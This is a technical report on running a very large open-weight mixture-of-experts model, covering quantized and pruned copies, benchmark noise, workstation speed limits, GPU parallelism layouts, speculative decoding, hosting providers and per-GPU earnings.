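The compressed copy scored higher in every row, but the gains are almost certainly chance, because rounding a model's weights doesn't make it better at maths. The engine picks tokens partly at random, and rounding changes some borderline answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. With 90 attempts at this success rate, two equally good models would often differ by four or five percentage points. Chance could just as easily hide a loss of that size, so the AIME result can't rule out that compression made the model three points worse.

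AMD's scores also varied with the test setup. In one setup, the FP8 version scored 95.9% on GSM8K and AMD's MXFP4 copy scored about 95.6%, each with a standard error of 0.6 points. In other setups, the MXFP4 copy scored from 94.9% to 97.5%. Inferact's score for the FP8 version was six points lower than AMD's on the same problems, a much bigger gap than any between a compressed copy and the version it came from.

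NVIDIA published a better comparison. It tested its copy against the BF16 original, included harder questions and allowed much longer answers:

| Test | BF16 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 92.55 | 92.58 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert academic questions | 41.43 | 40.55 |
| SciCode: scientific programming | 54.44 | 56.21 |
| AA-LCR: questions about long documents | 71.50 | 71.63 |
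| IFBench: following precise instructions | 79.93 | 81.73 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: work at a command line | 76.03 | 76.40 |

NVFP4 scored higher on five of the six tests and 0.9 points lower on the other. The differences are again small enough to be noise, and this time the tests include long documents and tool use. Red Hat AI's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B NVFP4 FP8* reports a similar result on GPQA Diamond, with 92.6 for the original and 92.9 to 93.1 for three NVFP4 copies. That test has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a point.

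NVIDIA's BF16 scores also come from one of the few tests of the published weights. They are two to three points below Qwen's published scores for Qwen3.8-Max on Humanity's Last Exam and IFBench, and more than ten points below on Terminal-Bench. These gaps don't show that the download is weaker than the hosted model, because Qwen used a different harness for Terminal-Bench and may have set different limits on answer length.

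All these tests are much shorter than the jobs Alibaba advertised, such as the 16-day software project. Suppose compression makes the model go wrong at one extra step in every thousand. The model would then fail about 1% more often on a ten-step maths problem, which a test like GSM8K could easily miss. Its chance of completing 500 steps without such an error would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. An agent can notice and correct some of its mistakes, so the real loss would be smaller, but measuring it would take tests with hundreds of steps.

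### Removing a quarter of the experts

Another way to shrink the model is to delete some of its experts. Red Hat published an NVFP4 copy that keeps 384 of the 512 experts in each layer. Red Hat chose which to delete using REAP (Router-weighted Expert Activation Pruning), a method from *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025).

REAP begins by running sample text through the model and recording which tokens each router sends to each expert. When several experts process a token, the router gives each one a weight that determines how much its output counts. REAP multiplies that weight by the size of the expert's output, then averages the result over all the tokens the expert received:

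score = average of (router weight × size of output)

It deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer without retraining the model, and the router then picks its ten from those that remain.

Because the score is an average, processing more tokens doesn't in itself raise an expert's score. Suppose one expert processes 1,000 tokens with a router weight of 0.05 and an output of size 2, while another processes 20 tokens with a weight of 0.3 and an output of size 4. Their scores are 0.1 and 1.2, so REAP would delete the first. A method that counted tokens would delete the second, which may specialise in something rare. When Lasby and colleagues used token counts to choose which quarter of the experts to delete from Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, the model's score on fixing real software bugs fell from 55.4% to zero.

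REAP did far better, though not on everything:

| Model and test | Original | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, fixing software bugs | 54.0% | 54.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, tool use over several turns | 38.0% | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K2, fixing software bugs | 55.4% | 58.0% | 57.6% |
| Kimi K2, tool use over several turns | 35.5% | 26.3% | 16.4% |

Lasby and colleagues call the compression "near-lossless" for writing code, and the table supports that. But Kimi K2 lost a quarter of its score on multi-turn tool use, which is closer to the work people want from a model advertised for long agent tasks.

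Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, tested REAP on five jobs that the web-hosting company Hostinger gives to language models. With a quarter of its experts removed, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did about as well as before at sorting products and writing marketing emails, and slightly better at picking out brand names. On short descriptions of web domains, its pass rate fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. Many of the failed non-English descriptions had copied an English phrase from the prompt. With half the experts removed, the emails got much worse, mostly because of broken formatting rather than poor writing. The model produced invalid JSON (a data format that other software has to read), layouts that broke on phones, or text that didn't stop. Multiple-choice tests can't detect these failures, which a customer would notice at once.

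vLLM's guide lists Red Hat's pruned copy of the open checkpoint without any quality scores, so these other models are the best available indication of what it may have lost. The open checkpoint has four times as many experts per layer as the 30-billion-parameter model, which may make each one easier to spare. On the other hand, Red Hat combined pruning with 4-bit rounding, and the two kinds of damage may not simply add up. The choice of sample text matters too. When Lasby and colleagues used general web text in place of code, some of their pruned models could no longer write any working code.

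Pruning saves 0.31 TB compared with Inferact's NVFP4 copy, or 38 GB on each of eight GPUs. It doesn't reduce the number of GPUs vLLM recommends, but the freed memory may make it practical to run the model on a single server of eight B200s, which SGLang's developers considered too short of memory for the full NVFP4 version. Pruning doesn't reduce the computation per token, since each token still goes through ten selected experts.

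### Copies for workstations

Unsloth, a company that makes software for running models locally, published copies in GGUF. This is the file format of llama.cpp, a free program that can run a model on ordinary processors, graphics cards or both. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 - How to Run Locally* gives these sizes:

| Copy | Size | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 4.9 TB | 16 |
| 8-bit | 2.6 TB | 8.5 |
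| 2-bit | 657 GB | 2.2 |
| 1-bit, standard | 508 GB | 1.7 |
| 1-bit, smallest | 397 GB | 1.3 |

The 1-bit copies replace each group of eight weights with the closest pattern from a fixed list and store the pattern's number instead of the weights. Each pattern is a row of eight values close to −1, 0 or 1, so 6,561 patterns are possible. llama.cpp's standard 1-bit format uses 2,048 of them, which takes 11 bits per group, and scales bring the average to 1.56 bits per weight. For its smallest copy, Unsloth cut the list to 256 patterns, which takes 8 bits per group and lowers the average to 1.19 bits per weight.

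The two 1-bit files differ by 111 GB. The smaller format saves 0.375 bits per weight, so the difference corresponds to 2.37 trillion weights, almost exactly the number in the experts. Unsloth therefore seems to have used the 1-bit formats for nearly all the experts and nothing else. In the smallest copy, the experts take up about 353 GB, which leaves 44 GB for the other 44 billion parameters, or about eight bits each.

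Unsloth recommends at least 450 GB of combined ordinary and graphics memory for the smallest copy. This copy also needs Unsloth's modified version of llama.cpp, while the 508 GB copy works with the standard one. To find the smallest copy on Hugging Face, people have to search for "Q1_0", the name of an existing format that Unsloth borrowed so that the site would list the file.

### How fast a workstation can be

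To write a token, the machine has to read every active parameter from memory. When it serves one user, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so there is a simple upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Multiplying 95 billion active parameters by the average of 1.3 bits gives about 15 GB per token. That is far too low, because the parameters outside the experts take up more bits and the model uses all of them every time. The 51 billion active parameters in the experts take up 7.6 GB and the rest about 44 GB, for a total of 52 GB. The limits for three machines with enough memory are:

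| Machine | Memory bandwidth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation with eight channels of DDR5-6400 memory | 410 GB/s | 8 tokens per second |
| Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra chip and 512 GB | 819 GB/s | 16 tokens per second |
| The same workstation plus a 96 GB RTX PRO 6000 graphics card | 410 and 1,792 GB/s | 23 tokens per second |

The graphics card nearly triples the workstation's limit because it can hold the 44 GB used for every token, while the experts stay in ordinary memory. A machine with too little memory has to read some of the experts from disk. With 256 GB of memory, it would read roughly 3 GB per token, and a fast drive would limit the speed to about three tokens per second.

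Real speeds will be lower. Unsloth puts the speed for a single user at about 20 tokens per second on B200s, each of which can read about 8,000 GB per second. The formula would allow about 150 tokens per second even if only one GPU read at a time, so unpacking the weights and other work must take most of the time.

Even at its upper limit, the Mac would need more than 12 minutes to generate 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 2,000-token summary. Generating the 262,144 reasoning tokens that Qwen recommends allowing for long tasks would take four and a half hours.

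### What 1-bit compression costs

Unsloth's guide says that benchmarks of the new formats were still running. In the meantime, it gives results for "other large models". The file sizes imply about 2.7 trillion compressed weights, which points to Kimi K3:

| Format | Bits per weight | Same top choice as the original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 1-bit | 1.56 | 78.9% | 2.58 |
| Smallest 1-bit | 1.19 | 66.3% | 4.49 |

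The third column shows how often the compressed model and the original agree on the most likely next token. Perplexity measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions of a text. A score of 4.49 is about the uncertainty of choosing among four or five equally likely tokens.

Unsloth calls these "good results", which is hard to accept for the smallest format, since it disagrees with the original on about one token in three. Many of those disagreements are harmless, because a sentence can often continue in several good ways, but a single wrong token can break code or a tool call. By comparison, Unsloth's 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B agrees with its original 92 to 97% of the time. In Unsloth's guide to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which appears to use the same measure, agreement falls from 92% at four bits to 77% at one bit.

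Someone with a 512 GB machine might therefore be better off with Qwen3.8-27B. In 8-bit form it needs 31 GB, which raises the Mac's upper limit to at least 26 tokens per second. It also accepts images. On the August version of Artificial Analysis's index, it scored six points below the hosted Qwen3.8-Max. If 1-bit compression lowers the larger model's score by more than six points, the smaller model is better as well as faster.

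## How fast the model runs and how the work is divided

Eight GPUs running the open checkpoint can generate 101 tokens per second for one user, or 18 tokens per second for each of 128 users. Operators can improve both figures by splitting the model differently among the GPUs, processing prompts and generating answers on separate machines, and drafting tokens in advance.

### One user's speed and total output

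vLLM's engineers took these measurements on eight GB300s with Inferact's NVFP4 copy. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000:

| Requests at once | Tokens per second for each user | Time per token | Tokens per second per GPU, including prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 9.9 ms | 108 |
| 32 | 41.9 | 23.9 ms | 1,338 |
| 64 | 26.9 | 37.2 ms | 1,715 |
| 128 | 18.3 | 54.7 ms | 2,170 |

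With 128 requests at once, the GPUs process 20 times as many tokens per second as with one, but each user's answer arrives at less than a fifth of the speed. A summary with 10,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 tokens of text would take two minutes for a single user and eleven minutes when 128 users share the GPUs.

The last column can mislead because eight of every nine tokens it counts are prompt tokens. At 128 requests, each GPU processes about 1,930 prompt tokens per second and generates only about 240 output tokens.

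Serving many users at once raises the total number of tokens per second because the users share the reading of the weights. To write one token for one user, the GPUs read about 117 GB, of which 29 GB is for the experts that the token uses and 88 GB is for the parameters outside the experts. If the routers choose evenly, writing one token for each of 128 users requires about 92% of the experts, which brings the total to 1.3 TB. The GPUs therefore read eleven times as much to write 128 times as many tokens. Each user waits longer, though, because the reading, the arithmetic and the exchanges between GPUs all take more time.

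Memory speed explains only part of the wait for a single user. Eight GB300s can together read about 64 TB per second, so reading 117 GB should take 1.8 milliseconds, not 9.9. Much of the rest is fixed overhead. For each of the 92 layers, every GPU has to start several small programs and wait for results from the others. LMSYS's *Chasing the Batch-1 Floor* (2026) points out that this overhead can't be spread across requests when there is only one.

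Prefill and decode, the two phases of answering a request, also need different things from the hardware. In prefill, the engine has the whole prompt and can process thousands of tokens at once, so each weight it reads is used for many tokens and arithmetic usually limits its speed. In decode, it has only one new token per request. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) describes how this difference affects even the low-level code. When engineers gave large and small batches separate settings for another model, MiniMax M3, on AMD's MI355X, throughput rose by 8 to 9%.

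### Three ways to split the model

Operators can divide the model among GPUs in three main ways:

| Method | What each GPU holds | What the GPUs exchange | Where it does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, to add up in every layer | Fast answers for a few users |
| Expert parallelism | Some of each layer's experts, whole | Tokens on their way to and from their experts | High output for many users |
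| Pipeline parallelism | A run of consecutive layers | Tokens passing to the next run of layers | Reading prompts, or slow links between servers |

With tensor parallelism, all the GPUs work on the same token, so eight can read the weights it needs almost eight times as fast as one. But each GPU has only part of a layer's result, so the GPUs normally have to add their parts together twice per layer, once after attention and once after the experts, or 184 times per pass through the model. In decode, each addition covers only 16 KB per token, and most of the time it takes is spent starting and finishing the exchange. SGLang's developers gained 6 to 13% by merging the additions with the calculations before and after them.

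In prefill, the amount of data also becomes a problem. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, each addition covers 134 MB, which comes to 25 GB over the whole model. A pipeline of eight GPUs passes the same 134 MB across only seven boundaries, for a total of 0.9 GB.

In a pipeline, each token is on only one GPU at a time. For a single user, that GPU's memory speed of about 8 TB per second limits the NVFP4 version to 68 tokens per second, even without overhead. Pipelines handle prompts better because the engine can split a prompt into chunks. While the second GPU works on the first chunk, the first GPU starts on the second chunk. With eight chunks and eight GPUs, the work takes 15 steps and each GPU is busy for eight of them, but a steady stream of prompts can fill the idle steps.

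Expert parallelism wastes GPUs when there are few users, which is the opposite of tensor parallelism's weakness. With 16 GPUs, each holds 32 of a layer's 512 experts. A token's ten selected experts are on at most ten of those GPUs, so at least six have no selected expert to run. With hundreds of tokens, every GPU has work, and it can run whole experts instead of thin slices of all of them. However, some experts are selected more often than others, and every GPU has to wait for the busiest one. Engines reduce this wait by moving or copying the most frequently selected experts.

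Operators often combine methods. For high throughput with the FP8 version, vLLM divides 16 GPUs into four groups of four. Each group runs the attention layers for its own users (data parallelism) and splits those layers across its four GPUs (tensor parallelism). The experts are spread over all 16 GPUs. Because the model has four sets of keys and values, a group of four GPUs can store them without duplicates.

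vLLM reports up to 3,200 tokens per second per GPU for this layout. A similar one reaches 4,300 with the NVFP4 version, and vLLM calls the gap between this and the 2,170 in its earlier run "the cost of plain TP" (tensor parallelism). That probably overstates the effect of the layout. The faster run used 16 GPUs instead of eight, and vLLM does not say how many requests it handled. The slower run stopped at 128 requests, when output was still rising.

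The links between the GPUs also limit how the work can be divided. NVIDIA's GB300 rack joins 72 GPUs through links with a combined speed of 130 TB per second, so expert parallelism can spread well beyond one server. B300 servers have fast links only among their own eight GPUs. According to the Amazon guide, these links carry 14.4 TB per second, while the server's connection to other machines carries 0.8 TB per second. SGLang therefore uses a pipeline between servers for the FP8 version, which needs two B300 servers.

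### Separate machines for prefill and decode

When the same GPUs process prompts and generate answers, each new prompt takes GPU time from the answers in progress. Processing prompts in small chunks interrupts those answers less, while large chunks give new users their first token sooner. The Amazon guide suggests starting at 16,384 tokens per step, halfway between settings that favour steady output and those that favour a fast first token.

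An operator can avoid this compromise by giving prefill and decode separate GPUs, each with the layout that suits it. LMSYS compared a pipeline with expert parallelism for reading prompts of about 8,000 tokens:

| Version | Pipeline, tokens per second per GPU | Expert parallelism | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8, 16 GPUs | 5,231 | 3,421 | 1.53 times |
| NVFP4, 8 GPUs | 8,363 | 5,151 | 1.62 times |

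vLLM's advice in August to use pipelines only as a fallback was for GPUs that handle both phases. By November, engineers who work on vLLM were recommending pipelines for prefill too. *vLLM Singapore Meetup* (Simpson, 2026) describes tests by Thien Tran of Inferact on two GB300s with a different model, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. A pipeline processed up to 1.37 times as many tokens as a mix of tensor and expert parallelism. The mix still did better when users had to get their first token within 0.75 seconds. With a new scheduler, the pipeline did better for any limit above about half a second.

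After processing a prompt, the prefill GPUs send the results to the decode GPUs. For 8,192 tokens, the results include 386 MB of KV cache in FP8 and 289 MB of GDN tables. The two sides divide this data differently. A prefill GPU in a pipeline has all the keys and values for a few layers, while a decode GPU may need one set of keys and values from every layer. LMSYS added a staging buffer, where the prefill GPUs leave each finished chunk and the decode GPUs fetch the parts they need. The transfer can start before the whole prompt has been processed, and the operator can choose the number of GPUs on each side separately.

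LMSYS's best result was 5,126 tokens per second per GPU with the NVFP4 version, at 36 tokens per second per user. Two pipelines of six GPUs processed the prompts and eight GPUs generated the answers, for roughly 300 users at a time. The best FP8 result was 3,532 tokens per second per GPU, at 30 tokens per second per user.

LMSYS calculated the NVFP4 figure by dividing the total by the 20 GPUs in use, not the 24 it had allocated. Each six-GPU pipeline occupies two trays of four and leaves two GPUs idle. Dividing by 24 gives about 4,270 per GPU, almost the same as vLLM's 4,300 without separate machines. A larger installation could give the idle GPUs other work, but an operator with exactly six trays could not count on the full gain.

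NVIDIA's recipes for separate machines use tensor parallelism on both sides rather than pipelines, and run on 32 GB300s or 48 of the older GB200s. They include a script for measuring speed but no results.

### Drafting tokens ahead

Multi-token prediction (MTP) is a form of speculative decoding, in which the model checks several drafted tokens in one pass. Suppose the model is summarising a contract and has just written "The tenant must give":

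1. The small MTP component takes the main model's internal numbers for the latest token and drafts three more: "90", "days" and "notice".
2. The main model processes the latest token and the three drafts in one pass, as if they were part of a prompt. This shows what it would have written at each position.
3. The engine compares the two from left to right. The main model agrees with "90" and "days" but would have written "written" instead of "notice".
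4. The engine keeps "90 days", adds "written", throws away "notice" and starts again from there.

One pass has produced three tokens instead of one. If the main model had accepted all three drafts, it would also have added the next token, and the pass would have produced four. The usual acceptance rule leaves the probabilities of the final text unchanged, so drafting does not affect quality.

Checking four tokens takes less time than writing four in separate passes, because the GPUs read the attention weights and incur the fixed overhead only once. It still takes longer than writing one token. If the router selects experts for each token independently, the four tokens need about 39 different experts per layer, compared with ten for one token, and the GPUs have to read roughly 200 GB instead of 117 GB.

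Drafting three tokens at a time raised vLLM's speed for a single user from 133 to 304 tokens per second with the NVFP4 version on eight GPUs, and from 130 to 307 with the FP8 version on 16 GPUs. LMSYS reached 346 tokens per second on eight B300s, averaging 3.3 tokens per pass.

SGLang's developers also trained a separate drafting model, DSpark, which averages four tokens per pass. It reached 378 tokens per second, only 9% more than MTP, because each pass took longer. DSpark also needs its own memory, so SGLang's recipe for B300s shortens the context length to 200,000 tokens.

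Drafting is hard to combine with a pipeline because the MTP component needs both the table of token embeddings, which is on the pipeline's first GPU, and the final vocabulary layer, which is on the last. LMSYS solved this for separate prefill machines by giving the last GPU its own copy of the embeddings. SGLang still can't combine drafting with a pipeline when the same GPUs handle both prefill and decoding, so its recipe for FP8 on two B300 servers runs without drafting.

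### Undoing a rejected draft

When the main model rejects "notice", the engine has to remove that token's effects. In the full-attention layers, it can ignore the token's entry in the KV cache. A GDN table has no separate entry for each token, and the update may have completely overwritten an old value, so the engine can't recover the earlier table from the current one.

The usual solution, which PyTorch describes for SGLang, is to save a copy of the table after every drafted token. Writing the copies takes time as well as memory. With three drafts and 32-bit tables, 128 requests would write almost 300 GB of copies per pass, about a fifth as much data as the GPUs read in weights.

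GDN layers move a lot of data relative to the arithmetic they do. For every token, a GPU normally reads the whole table from memory and writes it back, while doing less than one calculation per byte, according to *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a special chip that keeps the table in place.

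ReplaySSM, the option that saves each drafted token's inputs instead of a whole table, reduces the traffic in software. Its name refers to state space models, a family of designs that keep a running summary of the text. The engine keeps the last confirmed table and a short list of inputs:

- To reject a token, the engine drops its inputs from the list.
- To accept one, it keeps the inputs and applies them to the table later, in the original order.

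*Snakes and Ladders*, a 2024 paper, had proposed a similar method under the name "Activation Replay".

GDN needs one extra step because the difference each token writes into the table depends on what earlier tokens wrote. Computing these differences one by one would be slow, so *ReplaySSM*, the post that introduced the method, treats them as a small set of simultaneous equations, one per drafted token, and solves them together.

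The post reports tests on Qwen3.5-122B, a smaller model with the same mix of layers. Drafting six tokens made the GDN calculation take 4.85 times as long with vLLM's existing code and between 1.27 and 1.72 times as long with ReplaySSM. In tests on several hybrid models, ReplaySSM with drafting produced up to 1.96 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding, while on busy servers vLLM's existing drafting was slower than no drafting.

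The open checkpoint will probably gain less because it has about 20 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-122B, so reading weights takes up more of each pass. LMSYS reports only that its version for the open checkpoint causes no measurable slowdown. That version updates the table after every check, whereas the original waits until its list is full. Updating more often lets SGLang save the table for prefix caching. The option saves memory but is off by default.

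### One drafted token or three

vLLM advises operators to draft three tokens and says that drafting one is "not worth it". Amazon's engineers, who also used vLLM, recommend one as a starting point and measured 12.6% more output when they combined it with expert parallelism. The tests differed in several ways:

| | vLLM, one draft | Amazon, one draft | vLLM, three drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 GB300s | 8 B300s | 8 GB300s |
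| Prompt and answer, in tokens | Probably 8,000 and 1,000 | 1,024 and 1,024 | Not stated |
| Requests at once | 1 to 256 | 32 | Probably 1 |
| Result | 3.4% gain at 1 request, 9% loss at 128, 23% loss at 256 | 6.2% gain, or 12.6% with expert parallelism | 2.3 times the speed per user |

Amazon's 6.2% gain with one draft is for output over the whole test, including the wait for the first token. The time between tokens fell from 17.97 to 17.33 milliseconds, so generation after the first token was about 3.7% faster, almost the same as vLLM's 3.4% with one draft and a single request.

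The rest of Amazon's gain came mainly from a shorter wait for the first token, which fell 59%, from 1,244 to 513 milliseconds. The way the test worked is a likelier reason for this than the one given in the Amazon guide, that MTP predicts the first tokens while the engine is still finishing the prompt. All the answers had the same length, so without drafting, requests that started together also finished together, and up to 32 new prompts then arrived at once and had to queue. With drafting, answers finished at different times, so the new prompts were more spread out. Real users don't start and stop in unison, so the wait on a public service is unlikely to fall by as much.

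Amazon's results for expert parallelism are also hard to interpret. The technique added 1.0% by itself but about 6% on top of drafting. The guide gives one result per set-up, with no repeat runs to show how much of this was chance.

It is unclear why three drafts helped so much more than one. vLLM found that the main model accepted 64.8% of single drafts, which gives 1.65 tokens per pass. If later drafts were accepted at the same rate, three would give 2.34 tokens per pass. Speed could then rise 2.3-fold only if checking took almost no extra time, but with one draft the extra time cancelled nearly the whole benefit. vLLM probably ran the two tests with different software or different text. On the same number of GPUs, its speed without drafting was 101 tokens per second in the run with many users and 133 in the test with three drafts.

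On a busy server, drafting helps less because checking the drafts takes time that the GPUs could spend on other users. vLLM attributes its losses at 128 and 256 requests to this. The copies of the GDN tables may have contributed, since *ReplaySSM* found that they slowed vLLM's drafting at high loads. SGLang turns drafting off in its high-throughput recipes, and the Amazon guide suggests considering the same under heavy load.

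LMSYS nevertheless found that, with separate prefill machines, MTP increased total output by 10% and multiplied each user's speed by 2.33, which implies that the server handled about half as many users at once. LMSYS also fixed the number of accepted tokens at an average of 3.3 per pass instead of letting the text determine it. With three drafts, that requires the main model to accept about 87% of them, well above the 64.8% that vLLM measured for one. LMSYS's peak of 5,126 tokens per second assumes the same average, so an operator whose users write less predictable text may not reach it.

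### Independent measurements

Nearly all these figures come from companies that make the chips or the inference engines, and these companies don't check one another's figures. vLLM's team developed its code for the model with NVIDIA and AMD, and LMSYS worked with both companies and with Qwen. vLLM and LMSYS published speeds for the model only on NVIDIA's chips, although both support AMD's.

NVIDIA's announcement gives speeds of "over 4K" tokens per second per GPU and over 350 per user for the FP8 version, but a customer can't have both at once. When LMSYS gave one user 362 tokens per second, output was only 220 per GPU. NVIDIA does not state the prompt length, so it is unclear why its per-GPU figure is higher than LMSYS's 3,532 and vLLM's 3,200.

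SemiAnalysis runs independent benchmarks of AI chips but appears not to have tested the open checkpoint. Its results for the largest Qwen3.5 model show how much speed depends on the type of work. When it replayed real coding sessions, a GB300 handled about 135,000 tokens per second, at 138 tokens per second per user, roughly four times the total for AMD's MI355X. This figure is high partly because most of the text was already in the cache. Coding agents send the same long history at every step, so tests with fresh prompts of 8,000 tokens may be a poor guide to how many steps a server can handle.

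Artificial Analysis has measured how long companies that host the open checkpoint take to return the first token of an answer. In late November, its *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed average waits of 25.9 seconds for Modal, 26.2 for Fireworks and 60.4 for DigitalOcean. Its main page for the model listed 121 seconds for Alibaba's own API, against a median of 18 for large open models. These times include the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, so they are much longer than the 0.5 to 1.2 seconds in Amazon's test. The differences between hosts probably come mostly from hardware, settings and load, though the pages don't describe any of these.

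The hosted September snapshot was also slow. Artificial Analysis measured 66 tokens per second, including the wait for the first token, and 43.3 minutes per task on its Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 11.7 minutes for comparable models. The snapshot took longer mainly because it wrote 2.3 times as many tokens as the median model, and to a lesser extent because it wrote them more slowly.

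## Hosting companies and the cost of running the model

At least eight companies besides Alibaba have offered the open checkpoint, and most charge Alibaba's price of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. At those prices, a GPU can earn about $45 an hour when hundreds of people share it, or $1 an hour when only one person uses it. Whether running the model is profitable therefore depends mostly on how busy the GPUs are.

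### Hosts and resellers

NVIDIA's launch announcement named DeepInfra, DigitalOcean, Fireworks AI, Modal and OpenRouter as places to try the model. The first four run models on GPUs, while OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests on to hosts. vLLM thanked DigitalOcean and Together AI for help with early testing, so both probably had the files before the public did. By late August, according to a copy of OpenRouter's page, it had five hosts for the model, namely Novita, SiliconFlow, Venice, Together AI and Alibaba itself. The cloud company Vultr also added the model to its library. Amazon instead published a guide for customers who want to run the model on rented servers.

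Alibaba charges the same API price for the open checkpoint as for Qwen3.8-Max, which can also read images. Alibaba's API customers therefore have little reason to choose the open checkpoint, except perhaps to test it before downloading it.

Some companies that appear to host the model only resell Alibaba's service. Cloudflare's *Qwen 3.8 Max* describes a model that accepts images and video, and says that requests go through DashScope, Alibaba's API. Using Cloudflare's version therefore does not keep documents away from Alibaba.

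Fireworks is harder to classify. Fireworks AI's *Qwen 3.8 Max* (2026) gives a creation date of 5 August, a week before Alibaba published the weights, and lists image input, which the published weights lack. But it also offers the model on dedicated GPUs, which suggests that Fireworks runs it on its own machines. Alibaba may have given Fireworks the full model privately. Doolpa's *Qwen 3.6-Plus Debuts on Fireworks AI in Landmark Alibaba Partnership* (2026) describes an earlier arrangement between the two companies, from May, that covered a model with closed weights. Fireworks lists the open checkpoint separately.

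Novita likewise sold Qwen3.8-Max by 3 August, at Alibaba's price, when nobody outside could download anything. It later offered the open checkpoint too.

### What the hosts charge

The table gives prices per million tokens. The cached input prices for Modal and DigitalOcean were calculated from the blended prices that Artificial Analysis published in late November. Those blended prices are based on seven cached input tokens and two uncached ones for each output token.

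| Host | Date | Input | Cached input | Output | Context length | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | 13 August | $1.80 | $0.18 | $5.40 | 262,144 | FP4 |
| DeepInfra | 2 September | $2.00 | $0.20 | $6.00 | 262,144 | FP4 |
| Together AI | 4 September | $2.50 | $0.50 | $6.25 | 1,010,000 | – |
| SiliconFlow | September | $2.00 | $0.25 | $6.00 | 1,049,000 | FP8 |
| Fireworks | November | $2.00 | $0.25 | $6.00 | – | – |
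| Modal | November | $2.00 | $0.25 | $6.00 | – | – |
| DigitalOcean | November | $2.00 | $0.20 | $6.00 | – | – |

DeepInfra was the only host known to undercut Alibaba's main prices. It charged 10% less the day after the release, but by 2 September its prices had risen to $2 and $6, and only its cached input was still cheaper than Alibaba's. DigitalOcean has the same small discount on cached input, which lowers its blended price to $1.14, 3% below Fireworks and Modal.

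CloudPrice, a price comparison site, listed Together AI's prices as $2.50 and $6.25, while Maxim, which also catalogues models, listed them as $2 and $6 in August. Together may have raised its prices, or one of the sites may be wrong. By mid-November, OpenRouter no longer listed Together as a host of the model.

SiliconFlow and DeepInfra both charged $2 and $6, but SiliconFlow offered FP8 weights and a million-token context, while DeepInfra offered 4-bit weights and a quarter of the context. The difference in precision probably matters little, because the 4-bit copies did well in tests, but the difference in context could matter to someone with very long documents. SiliconFlow's limit is slightly above the 1,010,000 tokens that Qwen says the model supports. ModelCompare gives a limit of 262,000 tokens for Fireworks' listing of Qwen3.8-Max, the one that accepts images.

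Competition among hosts has not pushed the main prices below Alibaba's, although *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* predicted it would. Alibaba offered the biggest discount on CloudPrice's list, charging half price ($1 and $3) for batch jobs, where the customer can wait for the results.

Hosts differ in speed. On 17 November, OpenRouter's *Qwen* page for the open checkpoint showed four hosts generating between 45 and 100 tokens per second. It showed five hosts on 22 November, with speeds from 20 to 115, and four on 26 November, with speeds from 36 to 111. By then Novita had left and Fireworks had joined. No comparable speeds are available for August.

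### Why the same list price leads to different bills

Cached input costs an eighth of the normal price at most hosts, so the bill depends heavily on how much of the input comes from the cache. OpenRouter reports this for each host. On 26 November, when all four charged $2 for new input and $0.25 for cached input, the figures were:

| Input read from the cache | Average price per million input tokens | Share of tokens on OpenRouter |
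|---|---|---|
| 92.4% | $0.38 | 4.4% |
| 81.2% | $0.58 | 52.8% |
| 55.4% | $1.03 | 29.5% |
| 50.6% | $1.10 | 13.4% |

Customers of the last host paid nearly three times as much for input as customers of the first. Part of the gap may come from the customers, because coding agents repeat far more text than people who ask unrelated questions. The host also matters, because it has to keep old text in memory long enough and send each follow-up request to a machine that still has it.

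Across the four hosts, about 70% of input came from the cache, for an average price of roughly $0.77. NVIDIA assumes the same cached share in the standard chat test in its deployment guide. These rates are more useful than list prices for comparing hosts, because the list prices are nearly identical.

### Whether hosts pay Alibaba

No host appears to have disclosed a licence agreement with Alibaba for the open checkpoint, though some probably need one. DigitalOcean's annual revenue, for example, is far above the licence's $50 million threshold.

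Open Source For You reported in August that DigitalOcean, Together AI and Fireworks had already made commercial agreements or partnerships around Chinese open-weight models. Alibaba had not yet settled its terms, so the report is not evidence of agreements for Qwen3.8. The closest known arrangement is Fireworks' partnership with Alibaba, which began with a different model.

Alibaba used to charge developers who ran Qwen on its cloud, while those who used their own data centres mostly paid nothing, according to 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026). Under a revenue share, hosts also pay Alibaba when they run the model on machines it doesn't own. At Moonshot's reported maximum of 30%, a host would keep $1.40 of its $2 price and $4.20 of its $6 price, but nobody outside the negotiations knows Alibaba's rate.

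### What a GPU earns in an hour

The speed tests by LMSYS and vLLM used prompts of about 8,192 tokens and answers of about 1,024. At Alibaba's list prices, one such request costs:

8,192 × $0.000002 + 1,024 × $0.000006 = $0.0225

Spread over all 9,216 tokens, this is $2.44 per million. Multiplying it by the number of tokens a GPU processes in an hour gives the GPU's earnings:

| Set-up | Tokens per second per GPU | Earnings per GPU-hour |
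|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, separate prefill and decode machines | 5,126 | $45 |
| The same, counting the four idle GPUs | 4,270 | $38 |
| vLLM, 128 requests at once on eight GPUs | 2,170 | $19 |
| vLLM, 32 requests at once | 1,338 | $12 |
| vLLM, one request at a time | 108 | $1 |

For a company that runs the model for its own staff, these are savings, the amount it would otherwise have paid for an API.

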